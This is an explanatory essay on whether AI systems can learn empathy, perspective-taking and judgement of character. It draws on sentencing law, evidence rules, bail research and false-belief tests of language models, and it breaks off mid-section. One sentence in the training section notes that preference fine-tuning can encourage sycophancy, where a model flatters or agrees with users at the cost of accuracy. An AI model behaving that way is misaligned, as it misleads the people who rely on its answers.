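# Can AI systems learn compassion, perspective-taking and the judgement of character?

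## What do compassion and character judgement mean, and where does law rely on them?

People who judge others, whether on a jury, in a bank or among friends, often try to see an act from the actor's point of view and ask what it shows about that person. Psychologists and philosophers call the abilities this takes theory of mind, perspective-taking, empathy and compassion. A person or a machine may have one of these abilities and lack the rest, so it matters which one is in question. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also tested for them in language models, which are AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce language, and then train further to follow instructions. Other kinds of AI already forecast whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will return to court.

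### The credit-score case

*The Empathy Gap* (D'Cruz, Kidder and Varshney, 2022) quotes a letter that a woman signing herself GH wrote in 2020 to Anna Tims, who answers readers' problems in the *Guardian*. In 2016 GH's bank had registered a default on her credit file after she missed three payments on a student overdraft. She was then in an abusive and controlling relationship, and her only income, statutory maternity pay, went straight to her partner. She had been forced to move hundreds of miles to a new city and could not divert her post. She learned of the default only after she had left him, and immediately began repaying it at £60 a month. When she wrote to Tims, her low credit score still kept her from buying a home, and she and her son were living in expensive, unsuitable rented accommodation.

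A reader of this letter can try to infer GH's mental state in 2016, for example that she had not heard about the default and never meant to cheat the bank. This takes theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to others and to reason from them. A confidence trickster may be excellent at it. The reader may also share some of GH's fear. Caring that she suffers and wanting it to stop is a third response, and an experienced debt adviser may want very much to help her without feeling any fear.

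A lender usually has a narrower interest. A credit score forecasts how likely a person is to do something, whatever their reasons. A character judgement assesses what a person's acts and reasons show about the kind of person they are, and the reasons matter most. Tims called the score a "blunt instrument" that registers a default "without the circumstances". GH's circumstances amount to an excusing condition, something such as coercion or blameless ignorance that removes or reduces blame for an act. D'Cruz and colleagues say her missed payments do not reveal a lack of conscientiousness, and they argue that no forecast, however accurate, can replace a judgement of character.

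### Empathy and compassion

*Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception* (Kidder, D'Cruz and Varshney, 2024) describes empathy as the signature human method of finding out what is in another person's mind, though not the only one. The word has no settled meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Edward Titchener introduced it into English as a translation of the German *Einfühlung*, with the work of the philosopher Theodor Lipps in mind. Its meaning has since broadened. In *These Things Called Empathy*, the psychologist Daniel Batson counts eight distinct phenomena that go by the name, including knowing what another person thinks and feels, copying their posture, coming to feel as they feel, being distressed at the sight of their suffering, and feeling concern for them.

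In *Will the Real Empathy Please Stand Up* (2011), the philosopher Amy Coplan argues against definitions of empathy broad enough to include everything from mimicry to high-level perspective-taking. In her chapter *Understanding Empathy* (2011), she defines empathy as a cognitive and affective process in which an observer imaginatively reconstructs another person's experience while clearly distinguishing themselves from that person. Kidder and colleagues present her account as three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for empathy.

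The first is affective matching: the observer shares the other person's feeling to some degree. Matching alone is only emotional contagion, as when someone who missed a joke cheers up at seeing friends laugh at it. Coplan therefore also requires other-oriented perspective-taking. Perspective-taking means working out how a situation looks to another person, given what that person knows, wants and has lived through, and it connects the feeling to its causes. The last condition is self-other differentiation, which means that the observer keeps their own identity and moral commitments. This matters for anyone who has to give a verdict, because it lets a magistrate understand why a man hit his brother and still convict him.

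The term "other-oriented" rules out a mistake that is easy to make with GH. Suppose a bank clerk imagines being in her place. The clerk has a salary, a phone and a settled address, and concludes, "I would have rung the bank and arranged to pay later." This is self-oriented perspective-taking, which Coplan calls "pseudo-empathy", because the clerk has put their own history into GH's circumstances. To imagine *being GH*, the clerk has to start from her situation. She had no income under her control, her letters were going to an old address, she was about to have a baby and she had reason to fear her partner. Ringing the bank seems much less simple in that situation. Self-oriented perspective-taking is also the more dangerous kind for a judge, because it feels like understanding and tends to end in blame.

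Compassion is concern for another's suffering together with a wish to relieve it. Zaki et al. (2016), in *Empathy*, count the motive to help as a component of empathy, along with sharing others' experience and "mentalizing" (working out mental states), whereas Kidder and colleagues distinguish compassion from empathy. The distinction is useful in practice because either can occur without the other. A torturer may know very well what his victim feels without wanting to relieve it, and a donor to famine relief may care a great deal about people whose lives the donor cannot imagine.

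### Guilt, excuse and sentence

To convict someone of most serious offences, a criminal court must make a finding about that person's state of mind. Lawyers call the state of mind that an offence requires, such as intention, recklessness or negligence, its *mens rea*. In United States murder trials, jurors' findings about what a defendant had planned came to determine whether he could be executed. At common law, every homicide that was not involuntary, provoked, justified or excused was murder, and the death penalty was automatic. In 1794 Pennsylvania limited the death penalty for murder to "wilful, deliberate and premeditated" killings, and within a generation most states had done something similar.

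That history comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), a case that involved intention, excuse and sentencing. In June 1974 four men robbed a convenience store in North Carolina. One of them, James Tyrone Woodson, had been drinking heavily that day. Even according to the prosecution's evidence, Luby Waxton, another of the four, hit him in the face and threatened to kill him to make him sober up and come along. A third man, Leonard Tucker, handed Woodson a rifle. Woodson stayed in the car as a lookout while Waxton and Tucker went in, and one of them (Waxton, according to the prosecution; Tucker, according to Waxton) shot and killed the cashier.

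North Carolina's statute counted any killing in the course of a robbery as first-degree murder, so the prosecution did not have to prove that Woodson wanted anyone to die. He said throughout that he was innocent because Waxton had coerced him, and he would not consider pleading guilty. The jury convicted him. Tucker, who had gone into the store, pleaded guilty to lesser offences, testified for the state and received a prison term of 20 to 30 years. Woodson was sentenced to death because the statute allowed no other sentence. His excuse had failed as a defence, and nobody could weigh it later as mitigation, meaning facts about an offender or offence that count towards a lighter sentence.

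The Supreme Court set the sentence aside by five votes to four. Justices Stewart, Powell and Stevens gave three grounds in the main opinion. First, American legislatures and juries had long since rejected automatic death sentences. Second, the statute gave juries no standards for deciding who should die, although they would go on deciding this informally by refusing to convict some defendants. Third, a process that ignores the offender's character and record, and the circumstances of the offence, leaves no room for "compassionate or mitigating factors stemming from the diverse frailties of humankind". The justices wrote that such a process treats the convicted as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass".

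*Woodson* requires less than people sometimes assume. Only three justices signed that reasoning; Brennan and Marshall agreed with the result for their own reasons. The three limited it to capital cases, because death cannot be undone, and described individual sentencing in other cases as enlightened policy, not a constitutional command. Kidder and colleagues cite the case as an example of what the computer scientists Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan have called the right to be an exception, a person's claim to have their own circumstances considered before a data-driven rule is applied to them. The case supports that right as a moral idea, but as law it would not help GH or a burglar.

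Two years later, in *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an Ohio statute that kept the sentencer in capital cases from giving independent weight to a defendant's character, record and circumstances. The Court noted that noncapital sentences can be adjusted afterwards, for example through parole. A parole board decides whether a prisoner may leave early under supervision. To do this, it forecasts how likely the prisoner is to offend again and judges character by considering whether the prisoner has come to see the crime differently. These tasks are easily confused, but a prisoner may have sincerely changed and still be likely to reoffend, or be unrepentant but too old to be dangerous.

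Remorse matters at the first sentencing as well. Before a federal judge passes sentence, the defendant may address the court in a statement called an allocution. Chief Justice John Roberts used this example in the U.S. Supreme Court's *2023 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2023) to illustrate why machines cannot fully replace the key actors in court. Roberts wrote that judges measure the sincerity of the statement, and that a shaking hand, a quivering voice, a bead of sweat or a fleeting break in eye contact can matter a great deal. A program that reads only the transcript gets none of these signs. But the passage offers no evidence that judges read them correctly. Roberts added that most people still trust humans more than machines to draw the right inferences from such clues, which may well be true even if that trust is misplaced.

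### Equity, and exceptions that become rules

The idea that a general rule may need correcting in a particular case is much older than the Eighth Amendment. Aristotle gave it its classic form in Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be general, but on some matters no general statement is right every time, and the lawgiver knows this and is not at fault. When applying the general rule would give the wrong result, equity (*epieikeia*) corrects it by deciding as the lawgiver would have decided with that case in view. Aristotle compares equity to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone. In the *Rhetoric* he adds that an equitable person pardons human failings, looks to the intention more than the deed, and considers what someone has been always or for the most part, not only what they are at the moment. So equity on his account requires both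 perspective-taking and a judgement of character over time.

Cardiff University's *Subjective Justice* (2024), a short essay on what makes a good judge, defends the same view. It argues that judges have to use moral judgement when rules conflict, don't cover a case, leave discretion or give an unjust result, and that compassion and honesty are as necessary for this as legal technique. The essay also treats the opposing view fairly. The reformers who wanted judges to be only "the mouth of the law", in Montesquieu's phrase, were reacting against courts that had made arbitrary decisions. Their successors favour formalism, which means deciding cases by legal rules and precedent alone, without weighing sympathy or wider fairness. Formalism can protect a defendant whom the judge dislikes.

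Legislatures can also write an exception into the rule itself, and they have begun to do so for debts like GH's. In June 2026, New York became the eighth US state to offer relief from coerced debt (CBS News, *Her ex racked up $7,000 of credit card debt, crumbling her finances*, 2026). Its law covers survivors of domestic violence, elder abuse and human trafficking. A survivor sends the creditor a notice. If the creditor accepts it, collection from the survivor stops, and the creditor may pursue the abuser instead. In Britain, the UK government's *Financial Inclusion Strategy* of November 2025 promises an approach to how coerced debt affects victims' credit files, which the charity Surviving Economic Abuse is to work on with lenders and the largest credit reference agencies. In polling for the debt charity StepChange (2026), 48% of UK adults who had experienced coerced debt reported at least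 one harm to their credit record.

These exceptions are also rules, and some cases fall outside them. The woman in the CBS News story saw her credit score fall from around 800 to 460 after her former husband ran up debt on a card in her name. The New York law will not help her, since it covers only debts from 17 June 2026 onwards. GH might well fall outside a scheme of this kind too, because nobody seems to have forced the overdraft on her; the abuse took away her means of paying it. Lenders worry about false claims, and New York narrowed its law after they objected. Somebody still has to decide whether a particular story is true and whether it excuses the person.

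### Limits on character evidence

Character plays a much smaller role when an American court decides what happened. The Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 404. Character Evidence; Crimes or Other Acts* (2015) bars the use of evidence of a person's character to prove that the person acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. If a shop sued GH in a US federal court over a bill that she said she had paid, it could not bring up her old default to show that she is the sort of person who does not pay.

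The official notes to the rule explain the ban mostly by the effect of character evidence on jurors. They quote a California law reform commission, which held that such evidence proves little and may be very prejudicial, because it distracts from what actually happened and "subtly permits the trier of fact to reward the good man". On this view, jurors can be right about a man's character but give it too much weight, and may end up punishing him for who he is. The underlying principle, according to Capra and Richter (2018) in *Character Assassination*, is that the American system was designed to convict defendants for their conduct, not for their general character or past misdeeds.

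The ban on character evidence has large exceptions. Under the "mercy rule", a criminal defendant may offer evidence of a relevant good trait, and the prosecutor may then rebut it. Either side may attack or support a witness's truthfulness within limits. Courts may also admit past acts for another purpose, such as proving motive, intent, knowledge or the absence of a mistake. A prosecutor can't use an earlier theft to show that the defendant has a thieving nature, but might be able to use it to show that the defendant knew the goods were stolen. A juror has to keep those two inferences separate, which cannot be easy. The committee that drafted the rule conceded that its pattern of exceptions rests "more in history and experience than in logic". In *The Case for Abolishing the Civil Character-Evidence Rule*, Goode (2024) argues for dropping the ban from civil trials altogether.

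*Woodson* and Rule 404 are consistent because they govern different decisions. A jury may not infer from a defendant's bad character that he fired the gun. Once the jury has found that he did, a sentencer choosing between life in prison and the death penalty must be free to consider his character. An AI system that processes the whole file at once, including the criminal record and the disputed facts, does not separate the two decisions unless someone designs it to.

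### How a language model is trained

Developers first split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model estimate the probability of every possible next token at each position. If the model gave the actual next token a probability *p*, its error there is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows as *p* falls. A training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The text includes novels, court judgments, advice columns and arguments between strangers, so predicting the next word well often means predicting what a mistaken or frightened person will say, although only the prediction counts and nobody has to label any belief or feeling. This stage, called pre-training, produces a model that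 continues text fluently but is an unreliable assistant. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples or rewards to change how it behaves. In one common method, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and developers adjust the first model so that its replies score higher. Other rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether a sum is right, or from models that grade replies against written principles. People often prefer replies that agree with them, so this stage can encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or fairness. In ordinary use the parameters stay fixed, and the user's text, called the prompt, changes only the model's input. The software usually picks each token partly at random from the estimated probabilities, so the same question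 can get different answers, and careful experimenters ask it many times.

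## How well do people read minds and character?

Anyone who claims that an AI system judges people as well as humans do has to specify the standard. It could be the average person, the best judge of character anyone can find, or a legal ideal, such as the requirement in *Woodson* that sentencers in capital cases consider each offender's character, record and circumstances. Psychologists have mostly measured average accuracy, which is lower than most people expect.

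### Thoughts and feelings

The psychologist William Ickes devised a widely used test of empathic accuracy, the ability to infer what someone else is thinking and feeling from moment to moment. Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, used it with nine men who had grown up in the Middle East. A student interviewed each man on film. The man then watched the recording, paused it wherever he remembered having a thought or feeling, and typed what it was. Later, White American students watched clips that ended at those moments and wrote down what they guessed he had been thinking.

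Raters then compare each guess with the original report. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, a guess earned two points for essentially the same content, one for similar content and none otherwise. A person's score was the percentage of possible points they earned, so a score of 20% could mean that they got one thought in five right or two in five half right.

Strangers score about 20% on mind-reading tests. In a 2011 interview with Meet Innovators, *What Are The Evolutionary Reasons For Not Having 100% Empathy?*, Ickes put the baseline at about 5% and close friends at 30%. Epley, in *Misunderstanding What Others Think, Believe, Feel, and Want*, quotes Ickes as saying that close friends and married couples score up to 35%. The men in the couples study averaged only 20% on their partners' thoughts, but scores from different films and raters are roughly comparable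 at best.

People also overestimate how well they read others. Epley, a psychologist, asked couples to predict each other's answers to 20 questions, each on a seven-point scale. The couples had been together for an average of ten years. They predicted 4.9 answers exactly, compared with 2.85 for random guessing, but believed they had got 12.6 right. In another experiment, volunteers watched films of people lying or telling the truth about being HIV positive. They were right 52% of the time but thought they were right 70% of the time. Learning more about the person on film made them more confident but no more accurate, which is worrying if a long hearing has the same effect on a judge.

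Most of the useful information is in the words. Hodges and Kezer describe experiments in which people who only heard a recording inferred a speaker's thoughts about as well as people who heard and saw it. Those who read a transcript did worse, but still better than those who saw the picture without intelligible speech. People and machines that work from transcripts are therefore at some disadvantage, but a smaller one than Chief Justice Roberts's examples of shaking hands and beads of sweat might suggest.

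Hodges and Kezer found that students' guesses about nine Middle Eastern men were more accurate when they were more stereotypical. The researchers had expected the opposite, perhaps because they assumed the stereotypes were more negative than they were. Kidder and colleagues contrast human empathy with a language model's reliance on patterns drawn from other people, but people evidently rely on such patterns too, and it sometimes helps them.

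Trying harder to imagine another person's point of view does not seem to improve accuracy. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley ran 25 experiments in which they told only some participants to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Participants then tried to read faces, spot fake smiles, detect lies or predict a spouse's preferences. About two thirds of the people surveyed beforehand expected the instruction to help. It made participants less egocentric and sometimes more confident, but overall, if anything, slightly less accurate. Talking to the person whose views they had to predict did help, so in GH's case the bank clerk would have learned more from a phone call than from trying to imagine the other person's point of view.

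None of these scores measures compassion. In *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links*, Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024) prefer the term "thought-feeling accuracy" over "empathic accuracy" to avoid suggesting that the scores do.

### Lies and remorse

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled research on 24,483 people who had tried to distinguish lies from truths in real time, without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. If half of all witnesses lie, the average observer will accuse 47 of every 100 liars and 39 of every 100 honest witnesses, so only about 55% of accusations will be correct.

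Experience makes little difference to how well people detect lies. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* reports average accuracy of 54.5% for people whose work should have taught them to spot lies, such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists, and 53.3% for novices. The difficulty may be due more to a lack of reliable cues than to the observers. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020), a review, concludes that decades of work have found no reliable non-verbal sign of lying, and that the popular theory of facial micro-expressions has no scientific support. *Accuracy of deception judgments* also reports that people do somewhat better with lies they can hear than with lies they can only see. People readily take someone who seems incompetent for a liar. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) gives a correlation of .59 between seeming incompetent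 and seeming deceptive, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

A judge at a trial has more information than participants had in most of these experiments. People tend to presume honesty until something makes them suspicious, such as an inconsistency or a warning from a third party, and cross-examination is meant to bring out such grounds for suspicion. The 54% figure is best read as a measure of how well people judge honesty from demeanour alone. It is weak evidence of how often courts reach the truth when they also have documents and other witnesses.

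Remorse is harder to study because nobody has an independent record of what an offender feels, so the evidence is indirect. *The Damaging Effects of Perceived Crocodile Tears for a Crier's Image* describes research with real recordings of people who appealed to the public for help in finding a missing relative they had murdered. Police officers judged the recordings with 50% accuracy, no better than laypeople. These people were feigning distress at a disappearance rather than regret for a crime, but an observer who cannot detect feigned distress has no obvious advantage in detecting feigned remorse.

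Observers also disagree with each other. *Sincerity Is in the Eye of the Beholder* draws on research in which 126 people imagined being the victim of a violent burglary and watched the same filmed apology from the offender. They rated its sincerity 3.80 on average on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.41, so some found it fairly sincere and others fairly insincere. The offender was played by an actor, and the experiment could not show which viewers were right.

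Tribunals that discipline British doctors nevertheless often ask whether a doctor's insight and remorse are "genuine", according to *Professional regulation and attitudinal issues* (2025). Since everyone knows roughly what a remorseful doctor is supposed to say, a doctor can prepare a "redemption script". But following it too closely can make the doctor seem insincere. In *Motala v GMC*, a doctor cast doubt on his sincerity by appearing to treat insight as a "box-ticking exercise".

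### Bloom's spotlight

The psychologist Paul Bloom makes a different objection to empathy. In *Against Empathy* (2016), which D'Cruz and colleagues quote, he argues that its "spotlight nature renders it innumerate and myopic". It focuses on one person and neglects everyone else. It favours people who are near to us or like us, and it ignores numbers, so one named sick child may move us more than a statistic about a thousand. A judge who feels for the defendant may likewise forget the people whom a lenient decision puts at risk, because they are not in the courtroom.

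D'Cruz and colleagues accept much of this. They say nobody should distribute disaster relief by focusing on one person, but judging whether someone deserves trust requires that focus. Someone has to look closely at GH's circumstances to see that they excuse her, and the number of other people in debt is irrelevant.

This seems right about a single case. But courts and banks decide thousands of cases, and the reply works for them only if everyone gets close attention in turn. If judges find some defendants easier to imagine than others, close attention to individuals will itself produce unequal treatment.

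There is good evidence that people do ration their concern in this way. *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals* combines four studies in which participants reported more concern for someone on their own political side than for someone on the other. The overall effect was large, at *r* = .44 (.52 for liberals and .36 for conservatives). A courtroom differs from a political experiment, and judges have a duty to resist such loyalties, but Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, cites research in which judges favoured people of their own ethnic group. Liu also cites a study in which the apparent trustworthiness of a convict's face predicted whether he was sentenced to death or to life in prison, and describes a "virtuous victim" effect, in which people rate someone's moral character about half a point higher on a nine-point scale just because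 another person has wronged them, although being wronged is no evidence of good character.

Empathy also takes effort, and people don't always make that effort. Eyal and colleagues note that considering another person's perspective requires time, motivation and attention, and that people fall back on their own point of view when any of these runs short. Hodges and colleagues speculate that empathy is like memorising phone numbers, which some people do better than others but nobody could do for everyone they meet. They suggest that whether people try at all may matter more than how good they are at it. This fits the working conditions of many courts, where a judge may see dozens of strangers in a day.

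### What bail judges attend to

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a court of this kind in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Before a court settlement in 2019, bail hearings for minor offences there typically lasted a minute or two, and magistrates nearly always followed a fixed price list. They now have real discretion over the more serious of these cases, including domestic violence and arrests while on pretrial release. They may release a defendant on a personal bond, which is a promise to return to court, or require payment first.

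The researchers tried to reproduce 22,361 such decisions, made by 21 magistrates from 2020 to early 2025, using a small decision tree for each magistrate. A decision tree predicts a decision from a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has an earlier warrant, and these trees used at most five questions per prediction. Age mattered for all 21 magistrates, the number of earlier warrants for 19, and a new charge while on pretrial release for 15. Whether the defendant was African American ranked among the 15 most important variables for 12 magistrates.

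On the full set of cases, the best tree matched at least 85% of decisions for only four of the 21 magistrates. That number rose to 17 after the researchers set aside about 18% of all cases, which none of the best trees for the magistrate concerned could predict. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the cases, so a rule that always predicted refusal would also do well overall. The better trees did more than predict refusal every time. One magistrate's tree was right about 92% of the time on the cases that were not set aside, and it was about equally good at predicting releases and refusals.

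The cases that Manchanda and colleagues set aside are the most relevant to individual attention. They read the paperwork for 100 of them. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with two boxes ticked. In others, the magistrate knew something that was not in the database. Two men faced the same charge of assaulting a family member, and the magistrate released only one because the other's attack was much more violent. Another defendant had missed a court date and explained that he had been in custody elsewhere at the time, which the magistrate wrote down before releasing him. The researchers treated these cases as noise, but being in custody is a textbook excusing condition, and the magistrate learned of it only by listening to the defendant.

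A magistrate may listen carefully to the defendant and still reach the same decision as the tree, because most cases are ordinary. So the trees do not show that magistrates ignore the person in front of them. The inconsistency between magistrates is harder to defend. When two cases looked alike in the records, the same magistrate decided them the same way 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so about 55% of the time. For one pair of magistrates, the trees predicted opposite decisions in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or under. Magistrates received slightly different mixes of cases, and cases with similar records can differ in ways that were not recorded. But unrecorded facts should also affect comparisons within one magistrate's cases, so they probably do not explain the whole gap.

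Whether judges forecast well is a separate matter from whether they are consistent. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, examined 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences in a large American city, where the only legal ground for requiring bail was the risk that a defendant would not come back to court. From a third of the cases they built a checklist with two items:

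| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

A court could release everyone who scores below 10.5 on the checklist. With one missed court date, a 40-year-old man scores 8 and would be released, while a 22-year-old man scores 12 and would need bail. Jung and colleagues estimate that this rule would release 84% of defendants without bail, compared with the 69% the judges released, which would halve the number who need bail. They estimate that the share who fail to appear would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. For nearly every one of the 23 judges with at least 1,000 cases, some cut-off on the statistical scores would have released more defendants and had fewer of them miss court. A complex model that used 64 pieces of information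 did hardly better than the checklist.

The judges did poorly partly because they were inconsistent. Some released more than 90% of defendants and others released about half. They also gave surprisingly little weight to defendants' records. Young defendants who had missed four or more court dates were released about as often as older ones who had missed one.

Jung and colleagues could not see how defendants who were not released would have behaved if they had been, and a judge may have noticed something about a defendant that was not in the file. They therefore tested how much their estimates would change if a hidden trait doubled a defendant's odds of release and also doubled or halved the odds of missing court. The estimates typically moved by about half a percentage point, and a trait strong enough to triple the odds moved them by about one point. This makes the finding fairly secure for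 forecasts, which are not the same as judgements of character.

### The average judge, the best judge and the legal ideal

The scores for reading thoughts and detecting lies describe average performance, as does most of the evidence on bail. A machine that beats these averages may still be poor, because 54% accuracy in detecting lies is too low for deciding who goes to prison.

Hardly anyone seems to be unusually good at detecting lies, which makes it difficult to use perceptive people as the standard for that skill. In *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, participants averaged 55.7% accuracy. How easy each speaker was to read stayed stable, but a participant's success on some recordings barely predicted their success on others, so the top scorer in such a group was probably lucky. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* also describes individual differences in accuracy as very small.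 Hodges and colleagues find more evidence of lasting differences between people in reading emotional expressions than in inferring thoughts.

Using a better method improves lie detection more than choosing better judges. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people reach around 70% accuracy when they score the content of a statement against set criteria, plan the interview strategically, or rely on a simple cue such as the amount of detail. That figure is a more sensible benchmark for the best human judgement than any individual's score. It is still low for a sensitive decision, and the methods require trained staff and time.

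The law has a different ideal, which concerns what a judge must consider and how sure the judge must be. In Harris County, a magistrate who wants to require payment for a minor offence must find "clear and convincing" evidence that the defendant may flee or endanger the public, and must give reasons. The trees and the checklist are only partly relevant to this standard. Wide differences between magistrates suggest that the standard is not properly applied to some defendants, since whether evidence is convincing should not depend on who hears the case. But greater consistency would not be enough. The magistrate who recorded why a man had missed court came closer to the ideal than the two-item checklist, which would have given him six points for a first missed date whatever the reason.

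## Can language models tell what another person knows and intends?

To excuse GH, her bank would have had to learn that she did not know about the default. A language model that advises on such a case has the whole file in its input, including facts the person never learned. It has to distinguish what happened from what the person believed was happening. Psychologists have tested children for this ability since the 1980s, and researchers now give versions of the same tests to language models.

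### The false-belief task

In a false-belief task, the test-taker predicts what someone with a mistaken belief will think or do. In one well-known example, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker says what that person believes is inside. The correct answer is "chocolate", even though the test-taker knows the bag contains popcorn. Young children tend to answer "popcorn", and most learn to answer correctly between the ages of about four and six.

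The right answer proves less about a language model than about a child. A model has probably processed many such stories in pre-training, and in most of them the person believes the label. The psychologist Tomer Ullman therefore made the bag transparent and left the misleading label on it. Now the finder can see the popcorn and has no false belief. One answer on its own settles little, but a pair of answers narrows down how a model could have produced them:

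| Closed bag | Transparent bag | What would produce this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | Popcorn | Tracking what the finder can see |
| Chocolate | Chocolate | Copying the label, or the usual ending of such stories |
| Popcorn | Popcorn | Reporting what is in the bag, whoever can see it |
| Popcorn | Chocolate | Confusion or chance |

Even the pair in the top row is inconclusive, because a model might have learned only that the word "transparent" reverses the usual answer. Researchers have to vary the story in many ways before that explanation becomes implausible.

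*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the dispute began. Michal Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that no model could have memorised them. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Ullman showed in 2023 that the earlier GPT-3.5 passed tasks in their original form but failed them after small changes, such as the transparent bag. The findings are compatible, and both concern models now several generations old.

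### Models that reason before they answer

Developers use automatically checked rewards to train many newer models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. To see whether this reasoning helps with stories about people, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and an unspecified version of Anthropic's Claude. They could switch off the reasoning for comparison only in Claude. They wrote their own altered stories because Ullman's are public and could have been in the training data.

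In one story, a shoe enthusiast called Jake finds a see-through shoebox that holds children's toys but is labelled "nike shoes". GPT-5, R1 and Claude with reasoning got full marks on both questions, about Jake's reaction and his belief, while Grok 3 mini and Claude without reasoning lost some marks. In another story, Jake packs the toys and writes the label himself. Claude without reasoning answered that Jake would believe the box held Nike shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it gave the correct answer. They conclude that training in reasoning mostly makes models more reliable at reaching answers they could already reach, and adds no new kind of understanding.

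Nearly every model failed on two of the altered stories. In the first, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and goes to school, and while he is away Lin moves it to an aquarium. The researchers' expected answer was that Adu will look in the aquarium, because he would see the flower as soon as he came in. GPT-5 earned half marks and the other models earned none. In the second story, the flower moves from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase, and no model earned any marks. Claude's reasoning summary misclassified this story as a "classic false belief task", as one would expect from a system that had learned the usual plot.

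De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models failed because they cannot picture the room, but the wording of the stories may have contributed as much. Both stories state that Adu "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", which a careful person could take to mean that he still believes the flower is where he left it. The researchers did not try the stories on people, so the models' scores of zero are weak evidence that models do worse than people.

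More worryingly, several reasoning models are very good at recognising false beliefs but often attribute them to people whose beliefs are true. De Haan and colleagues report benchmark results from earlier work that tested models on both kinds of belief. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that answers directly, was right on 38.5% of the false beliefs and 80.5% of the true ones. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 100% and 36%, and o3-mini at its highest effort setting, in early 2025, scored 99.5% and 28.5%. DeepSeek R1 was more balanced, at 77% and 59.5%. A test containing only false beliefs would not reveal the errors on true ones. An AI legal adviser with this tendency would be likely to describe a courier who knew exactly what was in his suitcase as innocently unaware of its contents.

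Understanding intentions takes more than tracking who saw what. In the Strange Stories test, which psychologists wrote for people, test-takers have to say why a character said something that is not literally true. The character may be trying to deceive someone, to joke, to spare someone's feelings, or to mislead an opponent who expects a lie. *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukacs and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with a human control group on an adapted version of the test. GPT-4o did about as well as the people, even in the hardest conditions. The performance of earlier and smaller models depended heavily on how many clues a story contained, and some did worse when it included irrelevant details.

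The 2025 models that de Haan and colleagues tested came close to a perfect score on their version, and GPT-5 achieved one. One of the few errors involved a story in which a boy cleaning the kitchen drops a packet of flour, which explodes everywhere, and his father walks in and says how clean everything is. Claude and Grok 3 mini both considered sarcasm but concluded that the father had not noticed the mess yet. Most people would reject this charitable, logically possible reading at once, because they know what an exploded bag of flour looks like.

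A model can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. To address this, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, use a handmade set of classic and altered false-belief tasks and write out the chains of reasoning that would validly lead to each answer. Researchers can then check whether a model's stated steps support its answer, and whether asking for steps improves the answer.

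In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every relevant belief in a story. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box but still get wrong what Bob thinks Alice believes. Across 895 short stories, the best model scored 61.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and invented beliefs. Labelling beliefs that the researchers supplied was easier, and the best accuracy was about 86%. The models had most trouble deciding which facts each character had access to. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, produced the reference lists used for scoring, so a low score partly measures disagreement with Claude. The researchers had first checked its method against 21 stories annotated by people.

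### Keeping track of who knows what

Courts often need to know what one person thought another person believed. A robber with a toy gun relies on the cashier believing it is real, and an accomplice's guilt may depend on whether he expected the cashier to believe that. Researchers call reasoning about such nested beliefs higher-order theory of mind. They usually count the order by the number of minds in the question, so "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" is second order.

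*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this count can be misleading. Suppose Amy and Ben both watch someone put a cake in the cupboard and later move it to the fridge. Amy thinks Ben believes the cake is in the fridge, which is where it is, so a respondent can answer a question about her view of his belief by tracking only the cake. If Ben had left the room before the move, the respondent would need to use both events. Amy would believe the cake is in the fridge because she saw it moved there, but she would think Ben believes it is in the cupboard because he saw it put there.

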